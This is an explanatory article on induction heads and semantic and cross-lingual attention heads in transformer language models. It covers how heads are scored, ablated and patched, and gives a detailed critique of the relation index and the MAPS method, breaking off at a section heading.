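# Semantic and cross-lingual induction heads in language models

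## Attention heads and ordinary induction

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and other language models. It continues repeated patterns in text. When the current word has occurred earlier in a document, the head finds that occurrence and raises the probability of the word that followed it. Induction heads form during training, without engineers building them in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) first described them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A few months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported them in every standard model examined that had more than one layer.

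Olsson and colleagues also proposed that a looser version of the same mechanism accounts for most of what large models learn from their prompts. Later researchers looked for heads of this kind and reported some that attend to one word and promote a different word related to it by grammar or meaning, and others that match a word with its translation. Judging those reports requires some knowledge of how a head works, and ordinary induction is the best-understood case.

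### Tokens, running vectors and logits

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 entries or more. The model starts by giving each token's position a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that encodes the token. In each layer, a dozen or more attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and blocks of neurons called MLPs process each position separately. Every component adds its result to the position's running vector, called the residual stream, so heads in later layers can use an earlier head's output unless something cancels it.

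After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the current position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector is a sum that includes each head's contribution, a researcher can multiply one head's contribution by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' scores it raised or lowered. This measures only the head's direct effect and misses any effect its output may have through later layers.

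### What a head reads and what it writes

Write $x_j$ for the running vector at position $j$. The output of one head at the current position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^{\top}(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The head learns the four $W$ matrices in training, and $d$ is the size of its internal vectors. $W_Q$ turns the current position's vector into a query, and $W_K$ turns every available position's vector into a key. A position's score is high when its key points in the same direction as the query. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one and measure how strongly the head attends to each position. $W_V$ extracts information from each attended vector, and $W_O$ writes it into the running vector at position $i$, in proportion to the attention.

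Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separate circuits. The query-key or QK circuit, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, decides which tokens the head attends to. The output-value or OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, decides what the head writes once it attends to a token. With $W_U$ for the unembedding, the product

$$W_U W_O W_V\, x_j$$

is a list with one number per vocabulary token: how much the head raises or lowers each token's logit when it attends fully to position $j$. The current position has no say in that list except through the attention weight.

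A head's attention pattern is computed separately from what it writes, so a head can promote wrong completions along with right ones. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that help complete "keep ... in" with "mind" and "keep ... at" with "bay". In both cases the head attends back to "keep", which raises "mind" and "bay" together, so it also promotes "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Such a head attends to one token and promotes a different one, without any repetition in the text. Researchers have known about this behaviour for at least as long as they have studied induction heads.

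### "Mr Dursley", step by step

Suppose a story contains "Mr Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mr" again. (Real tokenizers split "Dursley" into pieces, but this example treats it as one token.) A model that never saw the name in training can still predict "Dursley" next if two attention heads in different layers work together.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. At "Dursley" it attends to "Mr" and adds a record of "Mr" to the running vector there. That position now holds two facts: the token is "Dursley", and "Mr" came before it.
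2. At the later "Mr", the induction head, in a higher layer, forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from the records that the previous-token head left. The key at "Dursley" encodes "Mr", so query and key agree and the attention goes to "Dursley". This is prefix matching.
3. The OV circuit then reads the other fact at that position, the identity of "Dursley" itself, and writes a vector that raises the logit of "Dursley". This is copying.

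A single head could not do this, because its attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares, and without the earlier head the vector at "Dursley" contains no information about what came before it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer model with one head per layer and found the same arrangement in its weights. They also proved that, in a simplified version of this setup, training can change only 19 quantities. Three of the 19 grew large, one for each of the steps above, and a model restricted to those three formed its induction head slightly sooner.

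In a comment published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how well the standard account of induction describes real heads. In two-layer models, he replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage from deleting the head this repaired. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, exact matching on the preceding token recovered about 65%, and matching on the two preceding tokens added about 10 percentage points. Even in these small models, the matching rules failed to account for roughly a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributed.

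The rule also makes predictable mistakes. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" precedes "Dursley" twice before the first "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting this "Potter" during the stretch of training in which induction heads form. They also found signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, where an earlier head fetches the position number of the previous "Mr" and the induction head shifts it forward by one. Both mechanisms produce the same behaviour, which is one reason to define induction heads by their behaviour without specifying the mechanism.

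### Scoring a head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that does both prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The tokens are random so that a head can't rely on the patterns of ordinary language. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Dursley" after "Mr" simply because names tend to follow titles.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, state the prefix-matching score compactly. Draw 50 random tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_{50}$ and repeat them as $r'_1, \ldots, r'_{50}$. For a head with attention weights $a$,

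$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Each term is the attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. (For the last term, the token after $r_{50}$ is the start of the second copy.) They average over 1,000 random sequences and divide by the total attention, which puts the score between 0 and 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.014. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable because methods vary. For example, *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses four copies and excludes the most and least common tokens.

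Copying scores come in two versions. Olsson and colleagues run the head on random tokens, project its output through the unembedding and compute the attended token's share of the total increase in logits, on a scale from −1 to 1. The other version needs no input text. It is $\sum_k \lambda_k / \sum_k |\lambda_k|$, where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, the full matrix from input token to output logit ($W_E$ is the embedding). *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses this version, in which an ideal copier scores 1. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a group of tokens that raise one another's logits. The group can be the various spellings of one word or something as broad as all plural nouns. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced the statistic, warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens'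 own logits. A high eigenvalue score is therefore good evidence that a head raises the logits of tokens similar to the one it attends to, but weaker evidence that it raises the logit of that exact token.

### Ablation and activation patching

Scores describe what a head does but do not show whether the model depends on it. Ablation tests this by setting the head's output to zero or replacing it with its average output, then measuring how much worse the model performs. Zeroing puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the drop in performance may come from that unfamiliar state. Using the average reduces this problem, but *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that it does not remove the problem for unusual inputs.

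Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one component's activation is saved from a run on "The Louvre is in" and inserted into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model stores the language, so the method suits work on translation. Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient, and inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether it is necessary.

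Ablation is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had already mixed its heads together. On a task of repeating four-word lists in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the effects from that code were almost uncorrelated with those from a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Done correctly, ablating a top-five head cost 0.41 nats on average, against 0.03 for heads picked at random. (A nat is the unit of natural log-probability; losing 0.41 of them cuts the correct answer's probability by about a third.)

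Three of those five heads are in the model's first layer. Induction needs a record left by a head in an earlier layer, so these three cannot be induction heads, even though removing them hurts performance on the copying task. Huang therefore does not claim that the five compute induction, and a larger rerun found no reliable sign that they matter more for copying than for arithmetic. A small effect from ablation also does not show that a head was idle, because backup heads can take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such heads, which compensated for about 70% of the loss in one measurement.

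### Two things called in-context learning

In-context learning means that a model does better at a task because of material in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways that are easy to confuse.

One measure, used by Olsson and colleagues, compares a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, where loss is the negative log-probability the model gave to the correct token. Yin and Steinhardt call the gap the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues found a gap of about 0.4 nats in every model that had formed induction heads, from a two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters. This means that the correct token gets about one and a half times the probability late in the text that it gets early on.

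The more common meaning of in-context learning is few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives worked examples and the model answers a new case. Given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a literal induction head matches the final colon to an earlier one and copies what followed it, which produces a capital city, but the wrong one. A large model answers Lima, a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Small models have nearly the same token-loss difference as large ones but far less few-shot ability, so the token-loss difference cannot be used to measure few-shot ability. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations confirm that different heads are responsible for the two.

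### Where induction can loosen

Each of the two circuits allows a departure from the literal rule. In the QK circuit, the match can be approximate, because queries and keys are vectors and can be more or less alike. A stored "Mr" could therefore attract some attention from a later "Mrs" or "Monsieur". Olsson and colleagues built their larger hypothesis on approximate matching, now often called fuzzy induction, in which the earlier context only resembles the current one.

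On the OV side, the head can write a token other than the one it attends to. Even ordinary copying heads do this to a small degree. Elhage and colleagues noticed that attending to a token also slightly raises the probability of similar tokens, and that some heads in slightly larger models copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words but not the words themselves. Word-by-word translation needs both departures from ordinary induction, because the head has to match tokens across languages and then write the translation of the token it finds.

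Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, define semantic induction heads by their OV behaviour, meaning which tokens a head promotes when it attends to a given token. For example, a head attends to "pen" and raises the logit of "nice", which modifies "pen", or of "writing", which is what the pen is for. Their relation index measures how much a head favours the related token over the other tokens in the context when it attends strongly to that token's partner. The test does not require the current token to have occurred before, or the text to repeat. A head can qualify without any prefix matching, so "induction" applies only loosely.

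## Semantic induction heads and the relation index

Ren and colleagues write a relation as a triplet of attended token, link and related token, such as ("pen", modifier, "nice") or ("pen", used for, "writing"). (They call the two tokens "head token" and "tail token", which is unrelated to attention heads.) They calculate the relation index for every head in a model, plot the results as heatmaps and call the heads that stand out semantic induction heads, without setting a minimum score. The evidence that such heads exist therefore depends on how good the index is.

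### The model, the texts and the relations

The heatmaps are for InternLM2-1.8B, an open model with 1.8 billion parameters and 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. The texts are the 1,000 test items of AGENDA, a dataset that Koncel-Kedziorski, Bekal and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Text Generation from Knowledge Graphs with Graph Transformers* to train software that writes scientific abstracts. Each item pairs the abstract of an AI conference paper with a knowledge graph, which lists the entities in the abstract and the labelled links between them. Across the dataset, an abstract averages 141 tokens, 12.4 entities and 4.4 relations, so the test set should contain roughly 4,400 relations. A program called SciIE extracted the relations automatically. Ren and colleagues describe them as well annotated, but Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues list erroneous annotations among the drawbacks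 of automatic extraction.

To find grammatical relations, Ren and colleagues split the abstracts into sentences and parsed them with spaCy, an open-source language-processing library that links each word to a parent word. They kept the links from subjects to their verbs, from objects to their verbs, and from modifiers to the words they modify. The attended token is always the parent and the related token is the dependent, so a head for the subject relation has to attend to a verb and promote its subject.

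For semantic relations, they used the seven in the AGENDA graphs: part of, compare, used for, feature of, hyponym of (a kind of), evaluate for, and conjunction. Entities in these graphs often span several tokens, but the index compares single tokens, so they replaced every entity with a capital letter. They left out A, E, I, N, S and W because those letters often have their own meaning. They also deleted the most frequent function words. A sentence such as "We train a support vector machine for spam filtering" might become "train B C".

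The letters rule out one explanation of a high score, that the model learned the relation in training. A model may well have learned that support vector machines filter spam, but it can't have learned anything of the kind about B and C, so a head that links the two letters must be using the surrounding text. The grammar experiments keep the original words, so they don't rule this explanation out. A head could promote "nice" when it attends to "pen" just because the two words often occur together in the training data, much as the heads that Elhage and colleagues described promote "mind" when they attend to "keep".

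### Calculating the index

The relation index adapts the copying score in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*. Ren and colleagues replace the attended token's share of the head's boost with the related token's share, and they add a requirement on attention. Let $i$, $s$ and $r$ be the positions of the current, attended and related tokens, with $s, r \le i$.

1. Check the attention. The head must attend from $i$ to $s$ more than to any other position, and by a clear margin: $A_{is} / \max_{k \neq s} A_{ik} > 2.2$. If the head fails this test, skip the case.
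2. Multiply a running vector by the head's OV circuit and the unembedding, then apply a softmax. The result, $p$, is a probability for each of the 92,544 tokens in the vocabulary. It is the prediction the model would make if this head were the only component that contributed to the logits.
3. Pick out the probabilities of the tokens in the context up to position $i$, counting each distinct token once. Subtract their mean $\bar{p}$ and set negative results to zero: $q_k = \max(0,\; p_k - \bar{p})$.
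4. Divide the related token's remainder by the sum of all the remainders:

$$a = \frac{q_r}{\sum_{k} q_k}$$

5. Average $a$ over the current positions that passed the first step and over all triplets of the relation.

Suppose the text so far is "A nice pen lay there", the current token is "there", and a head attends mostly to "pen". Say that the second step gives these five probabilities, which add up to 0.20 and so have a mean of 0.04:

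| Token in the context | Probability | Minus the mean | After clipping | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice (related token) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| pen (attended token) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| lay | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| there | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The relation index for this case is 0.06/0.09, or about 0.67. Two-thirds of the head's preference among these tokens is for the modifier, and the rest is for copying "pen". A head that only copied would have an index of zero.

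The shares always add up to one. In a context of 20 different tokens, the average index is therefore 0.05, and an index of 0.3 is six times the average. Related tokens also have to split the total of one between them. If a head attends to "pen" in "a small red pen" and promotes "small" and "red" equally, neither can score above 0.5, however well the head tracks modifiers. A noun can have several modifiers, while a verb usually has one subject and one object, so modifiers may score lower for this reason alone.

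The index covers less than the definition. A head that attended to "France" and promoted "Paris" would fit the definition of a semantic induction head, but the index would not count this in a text that never mentions Paris, because the numerator has to be a token already in the context. The index measures only which of the words already in the context a head promotes. It also ignores what comes next in the text. The average runs over every later position that passes the attention test, whether or not the related token follows there, and usually it doesn't. Where it doesn't, a head that promotes "nice" makes the model's prediction slightly worse and still scores well.

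### What the heatmaps show

Before scoring individual heads, Ren and colleagues tested whether the model's attention reflects grammar. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to find each word's grammatical parent from the word embeddings and the attention weights of InternLM2-1.8B. After training on 200 sequences of fewer than 32 tokens, the probe found the right parent for 52% of tokens in another 100 sequences, which they call significantly better than random guessing.

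Random guessing is a weak comparison, though. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced the probe's design and tested it on BERT, an earlier model from Google. The probe found 77% of parents using BERT's attention and word embeddings, but 30% using the attention of a BERT with mostly random weights. A simple network given only the words and the distances between them, without attention, found 58%. That figure isn't directly comparable with InternLM2's 52%, because the texts differ and BERT attends in both directions while InternLM2 attends only backwards. But without a words-and-distance result for the AGENDA sentences, we can't tell how much of the 52% came from attention. The probe also uses only attention weights, whereas semantic induction heads are defined by what they write.

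The heads that stand out for subjects and objects have relation indexes close to 0.3. Those for modifiers score a bit lower, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that the model may have learned modifiers less well. About ten heads stand out for objects, while high scores for subjects are spread over more heads. As a baseline, Ren and colleagues recalculated the index using the 10th token in place of the related token in every triplet, and every head scored below 0.1.

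The scores depend on details of the calculation. In the first version of the paper, Ren and colleagues reported values close to 0.4 for the same two relations in the same model. The later version adds the rule that each distinct token counts once and states that both tokens must already have appeared. The heatmaps are safer to use as a ranking of heads than as measurements, whichever change moved the scores.

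The results were more concentrated in the letter experiments, where 5 to 15 heads stand out for each of the seven relations, or 1% to 4% of the model's heads. The heads for "used for", "hyponym of" and "conjunction" cluster most tightly. When Ren and colleagues swapped the attended and related tokens, some heads scored high in both directions, which they interpret as the model capturing relations that run both ways.

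They also asked which head scores highest on each individual triplet. For each relation, the same 5 to 15 or so heads repeatedly scored highest, and different relations shared some of these heads. Head 4 in layer 2, for example, turned up across the grammatical relations. They conclude that linguistic categories and model heads map onto each other many to many. A simpler explanation is that a shared head does something basic that happens to suit several relations, such as promoting a word next to the one it attends to. The heatmaps can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

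Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only English, only relations between two tokens or entities, and only models of about a billion parameters. Their evidence for a link with in-context learning comes from tracking the index through the training of a separate model.

### A high index with almost no effect

If all five probabilities in the worked example are divided by 1,000, the index is still 0.67. The related token, "nice", now has a probability of 0.0001 and the mean is 0.00004, so the index is 0.00006/0.00009. But the five tokens together hold only 0.02% of the probability, and the head is almost entirely promoting tokens that don't occur in the text. Dividing by 10,000 instead also leaves the index at 0.67, even though "nice" then has a probability of 0.00001, slightly below the 0.0000108 that every token in the vocabulary would get if the head wrote nothing.

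A weak head can also score well. Suppose a head adds 0.010, 0.007, 0.002, 0.001 and 0 to the logits of the five tokens, and nothing to any other. For numbers this small the softmax is nearly linear, so the index is again about 0.67. Adding 0.01 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by only about 1.01, which would noticeably affect few predictions. If the additions were a thousand times larger, at 10, 7, 2, 1 and 0, the softmax would exponentiate them, "nice" would be the only token above the mean, and the index would rise to 1. The size of a head's output can therefore change the index, but the size can't be inferred from the index.

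The attention test doesn't fill this gap, since it compares weights with each other and sets no minimum. In a sentence of 25 tokens, a head can pass with about 8% of its attention on the attended token if it spreads the rest evenly. In an abstract of 141 tokens, about 1.5% is enough. A head like this would add very little of the related token to the running vector. Ren and colleagues explain in an appendix that they chose 2.2 to keep only heads that attend exclusively to the attended token. In their data, the frequency of ratios above 2.2 fell below 5%, even among cases where the attended token already had the largest weight. Thresholds of 2.0 and 2.5 picked out a similar set of heads, but a ratio of this size doesn't amount to exclusive attention.

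The index also doesn't measure how often a head attends to the right token, because the calculation skips failed cases. A head that passes the test in a dozen cases can have the same index as one that passes in thousands. Counting which head ranks first for each triplet helps somewhat, since a head that rarely passes will rarely rank first. Ablating these heads would show whether the model's predictions depend on them, but Ren and colleagues did not do this.

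### Which token's vector goes into the formula

The second step of the calculation multiplies "a running vector" by the OV circuit, and the choice of vector matters a great deal. The OV circuit normally acts on the vector at the attended position, a convention that *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) also follows. The calculation of what a head does when it attends to "pen" should therefore start from the vector at "pen". Ren and colleagues' formula instead starts from the vector at the current position, which is "there" in the worked example. Both the first and the later version of the paper print the formula this way.

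There are three calculations that Ren and colleagues could have carried out, and each would give the heatmaps a different meaning.

If they used the current token's vector, as in the formula, then the probabilities in the second step would not depend on the attended token. The score would describe what the head writes when it attends to the current token, and the attention test would only select which cases to include. A head could score high because earlier layers had already brought some trace of "nice" into the vector at "there". The result would then not support the claim that attending to "pen" raises "nice".

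If the relation index was computed from the attended token's vector, it fits the definition, but that vector may not contain the relation. InternLM2 processes text from left to right, so the vector at any position holds information only about that token and the ones before it. In "train B C", the vector at "B" can't record that C comes next, so a head that attends to "B" can't read there that B is used for C. It could promote C only through some general tendency, such as promoting every letter. The other direction doesn't have this problem, because the vector at "C" can include a record of "B". The problem also disappears when an abstract mentions B again after C. The same limit applies to grammar. English subjects and adjectives usually come before the words they depend on, but objects usually follow their verb. A head that attends to "wrote" and promotes "letter" would have to rely on an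 association from training, because the vector at the verb can't include an object that comes later. On this reading, the score of about 0.3 for objects would mostly reflect which words tend to go together, with little or no parsing of the sentence. A head that scores high on a letter relation in both directions would also be hard to explain, since one of the two directions can't be read from a single sentence.

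The last possibility is that they used the head's actual output, which mixes the vectors of all positions in proportion to attention. The pseudocode for the copying score in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* works this way, and Ren and colleagues describe their own steps as similar, so their code may do the same. The risk is that ordinary copying gets mistaken for a relation. A head that gives 50% of its attention to "pen" and 20% to "nice" passes the test with a ratio of 2.5. If it copies whatever it attends to, it raises "nice" as well as "pen", and the increase for "nice" counts toward a relation that the head isn't using.

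The description of the method in words, "when attending to", suggests that the calculation used the attended vector or the actual output rather than the printed formula. The definition of $x$ is also loose. Ren and colleagues define it as the token's embedding, the vector before any layer has processed it, but the embedding of B is the same in every abstract, so it can't reflect what B stands for in one of them. The letter results are meaningful only if the calculation used each layer's running vector. Until someone repeats the calculation with the attended vector and checks that the same heads stand out, the heatmaps are weaker evidence than they look for heads that attend to one token and write a related one.

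### What the baseline leaves out

Replacing the related token with the 10th token of the text shows that heads don't favour arbitrary words. But a score below 0.1 is close to what you would expect from arithmetic alone. The 10th token enters the calculation only once it has appeared, so the context is at least ten tokens long, and shares that add up to one across ten or more different tokens average 0.1 or less.

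Real pairs often appear earlier. A sentence's subject and verb may both be among its first three tokens, and when only three tokens have appeared, an arbitrary token averages a third of the total. Suppose a sentence has 25 different tokens and a head passes the attention test equally often at every position once both tokens of the pair have appeared. An arbitrary token from the first three positions would then average about 0.10 over the sentence, and the 10th token about 0.06. That gap is too small to explain scores of 0.3, though it would be larger if heads pass the attention test mostly near the start of a sentence, where attention is spread over fewer tokens.

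Distance is a bigger problem. Words in a grammatical relation tend to sit close together in a predictable order, so a head that works purely by position can look as if it follows grammar. Studies of attention that predate Ren and colleagues' work controlled for this. Clark and colleagues compared each of BERT's heads with a rule that always chooses the word at a fixed distance. For direct objects, the best head reached 86.8% and the rule 40.0%, which is good evidence that the head follows grammar. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head reached 70.4% and the rule 70.2%. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, counted a head in a translation model as syntactic only if it beat the most common relative position by at least 10%. In an English-to-Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object scored 78% against 41%. The best head for finding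 a noun's adjective scored 74% against 72%, so it failed the test.

Those experiments measured where heads attend. Ren and colleagues measured what heads write, but token position can confound that measurement too. In the first step of ordinary induction, a previous-token head records at "pen" that the word before it was "nice". A head in any later layer could attend to "pen", read that record and promote "nice". It would score well on modifiers without any information about grammar, because English adjectives usually come directly before their nouns. The letter experiments make this easier by deleting function words. "B and C" becomes "B C", so a head that promotes the previous token would score high on conjunction in one direction.

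The letters add another confound, because the related token in these texts is always a capital letter, while the 10th token usually isn't. Elhage and colleagues found that copying heads slightly raise tokens similar to the one they attend to. A head that attends to B and promotes capital letters in general would therefore easily raise the related token more than an arbitrary one. If the text has mentioned three entities and the head raises their letters equally, each letter, including the related one, scores 0.33. Once the text has mentioned all 12 entities in an average abstract, each scores 0.08.

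Successor heads are another possible explanation. Gould and colleagues found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, a range that includes the size of InternLM2-1.8B. When such a head attends to a token from an ordered series, it promotes the next one, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "C" after "B". If Ren and colleagues assigned letters in alphabetical order as entities appeared, neighbouring entities would often have neighbouring letters, and a successor head that attended to B would promote C whatever the abstract said about them. This would produce a high score in one direction only, so it can't account for the heads that scored high in both. Assigning letters at random would remove the problem.

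A better baseline would keep everything the same except the relation. For grammar, that means comparing the related token with an unrelated one at the same distance from the attended token. For the letter experiments, it means comparing linked entities with unlinked pairs from the same abstract. There are plenty of unlinked pairs, since 12 entities make 66 possible pairs and the average abstract has about 4 relations. Some of them will be related in ways that SciIE doesn't label, which would make the difference look smaller than it is, so a clear gap would be hard to explain without the relation.

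## Heads that read one token and write a related one

The relation index is one measure of a more general ability to attend to one token and raise the logit of a different, related one. A head can do this by recall, using a link the model learned in training and stores in its weights, or by retrieval, using a link that only the text supplies. A head that attends to "France" and promotes "Paris" is recalling a capital, and it can do so even if the text never mentions Paris. In a story where Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and promotes "Yuki" is retrieving the link, since the model could not have learned in training where this Yuki lives.

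Editing the text is a quick way to tell whether a head is retrieving a token from it or recalling a learned association. If we change the story so that Omar lives there, a head that retrieves will promote "Omar", while a head that recalls will still promote "Paris" when it attends to "France".

Ren and colleagues didn't ablate their high-scoring heads, but researchers who scored heads in other ways have done so. Elhelo and Geva (2024) did this for recall in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, and Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) did it for retrieval in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*.

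### Reading recall off the weights

Recall is easiest to see in a model with one attention layer and no MLPs. Each head in such a model reads the token embeddings directly, so what it writes when it attends to a given token doesn't depend on the surrounding text. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out each head's OV circuit into a table that shows how strongly attending to each token promotes each possible next token. They found, for example, that attending to "Israel" promotes "nes". When the current token is "K", this helps the model complete "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament.

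These tables mostly showed copying. The eigenvalue measure classified 10 of the 12 heads in one model as copying heads. Copying heads also slightly raise the scores of similar tokens, so there is no sharp line between copying and recall. For example, a row for "France" could have "France" at the top and "French" and "Paris" lower down.

Elhelo and Geva turned these tables into a measuring tool for large models, which they call MAPS. For each head they calculate

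$$M = E\, W_{VO}\, U$$

where $E$ holds the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, $W_{VO}$ is the head's OV circuit and $U$ is the unembedding. (They write vectors as rows, so the order is the reverse of $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, the matrix behind the eigenvalue copying score.) The entry $M_{s,t}$ is the amount by which the head raises the logit of token $t$ when it attends to token $s$, assuming that the vector at $s$ is still the bare embedding. In a deep model it usually isn't, because the first MLP changes it before most heads get to read it. Elhelo and Geva therefore passed the embeddings through the first MLP in every model but the largest, which gave better results without this step. The whole calculation uses only the weights, so it needs no text and no run of the model.

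To score a head on a relation $R$, they took a list $D_R$ of token pairs that express it, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo), and counted how often the head strongly promotes the second token of a pair given the first:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[\, t \in \operatorname{top}_k(m_s) \,\right]$$

Here $m_s$ is the row of $M$ for token $s$, and the indicator is 1 if $t$ is among the $k$ tokens with the highest scores in that row. The value of $k$ is 10 for GPT-2 xl, Microsoft's Phi-2 and two Pythia models, whose vocabularies have about 50,000 tokens. It is 25 for two of Meta's Llama-3.1 models, because their vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more variants of each word. The test for copying is stricter, with $k$ at 1 and 3. The best head in Pythia 12B scores 0.97 for country to capital. Pythia's vocabulary has 32 country-capital pairs in which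 both names are single tokens, so for 31 of them the capital is among the ten tokens this head promotes most.

A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. To test whether this threshold is too lenient, Elhelo and Geva scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real OV circuits in each layer. None of these matrices passed in five of the models. In GPT-2 xl, 5 passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

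The 20 relations include simple operations such as word to first letter, facts such as product to company, grammar such as verb to past tense, and translation from English to French and Spanish. The table shows how many heads passed for the relations closest to this topic. Only the Llama models have translation scores, because the other models' vocabularies have too few foreign words as single tokens.

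| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Spanish translation | French translation | Capital of a country | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 7 | 12 | – | – | 60 | 35 |
| Phi-2 | 7 | 15 | – | – | 17 | 15 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 11 | – | – | 26 | 11 |
| Pythia 12B | 7 | 15 | – | – | 31 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 2 | 11 | 10 | 2 | 26 | 1 |

Heads that map a word to its synonym or its translation are rarer and weaker than heads that map a country to its capital. Across GPT-2 xl, the two Pythia models and the two Llama models, the best synonym head scores 0.36. The best Spanish translation head, in Llama-3.1 70B, scores 0.47, or about 16 of 34 pairs, and the best French translation head scores 0.22.

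Some of these heads may be copying heads that also promote similar tokens. "Cat" and "gato" probably have similar vectors in a multilingual model, so a head that attends to "cat" and mostly promotes "cat", "Cat" and "cats" could easily have "gato" among its top 25 tokens. The random matrices don't test for this, because a random matrix doesn't copy. The counts suggest that copying alone isn't enough to reach the synonym threshold, since at least 28 of the 35 copying heads in GPT-2 xl fall short of it. But synonym heads could still be copying heads that promote a wider range of similar tokens. A country and its capital are less alike in meaning than two synonyms, so a score of 0.97 for capitals is much harder to explain this way.

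MAPS also found heads that lower the related token's logit. In GPT-2 xl, 19 heads suppress the capital of the country they attend to. Across the models, 20% to 36% of the heads that passed for any relation suppress at least one relation. The relation index sets negative values to zero, so it would miss these heads. Some heads also implement relations from more than one of the four groups, including 38% of the heads that passed in GPT-2 xl and 11% in the Llama models. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that one head can implement several relations and several heads can implement the same one.

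A list of 20 relations can't show how common recall is, because a head may implement a relation nobody listed. Elhelo and Geva therefore also started from the heads themselves. For each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they picked the 30 tokens that the OV circuit amplifies most, collected the five tokens that the head promotes for each, and used GPT-4o to check for a pattern. GPT-4o identified one in 62% of the 2,224 heads. Its judgments of whether there was a pattern matched human judgments 80% of the time. Of 107 heads with a pattern that the researchers examined more closely, 38% linked words by meaning. One such pattern maps a period of time to a longer one, such as day to month and month to year.

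### From the weights to a running model

$M$ shows what a head would write if it attended fully to a token whose representation earlier layers had not changed. To test whether heads actually behave this way, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". They multiplied each head's actual output at "England" by the unembedding and checked whether "London" was among the top tokens. This gave each head a second score for each relation, which they compared with the score from its weights.

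In Llama-3.1 8B, when each head can attend only to the word itself, the two scores correlate at between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of 19 relations. The exceptions are word to last letter (0.67), product to company (0.46) and worker to workplace (0.44). The correlation is 0.79 for synonyms, 0.82 for Spanish and 0.71 for French.

Confining the attention makes the test easier, because the head then reads only one vector. With normal attention, most of the Llama correlations remain high, although word to last letter falls to 0.36. The drops are larger in the older models, from 0.90 to 0.67 for synonyms in Pythia 12B and from 0.88 to 0.45 for copying in Pythia 6.9B. The weights are therefore a good guide to which heads can recall a relation, but are less reliable for predicting which heads will do so in a given sentence.

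The link also holds for multi-token words. Elhelo and Geva repeated the comparison with such words for 11 relations in GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models. In 53 of 64 cases, the correlation was higher than the single-token figure or at most 0.05 below it.

### Removing the heads that recall

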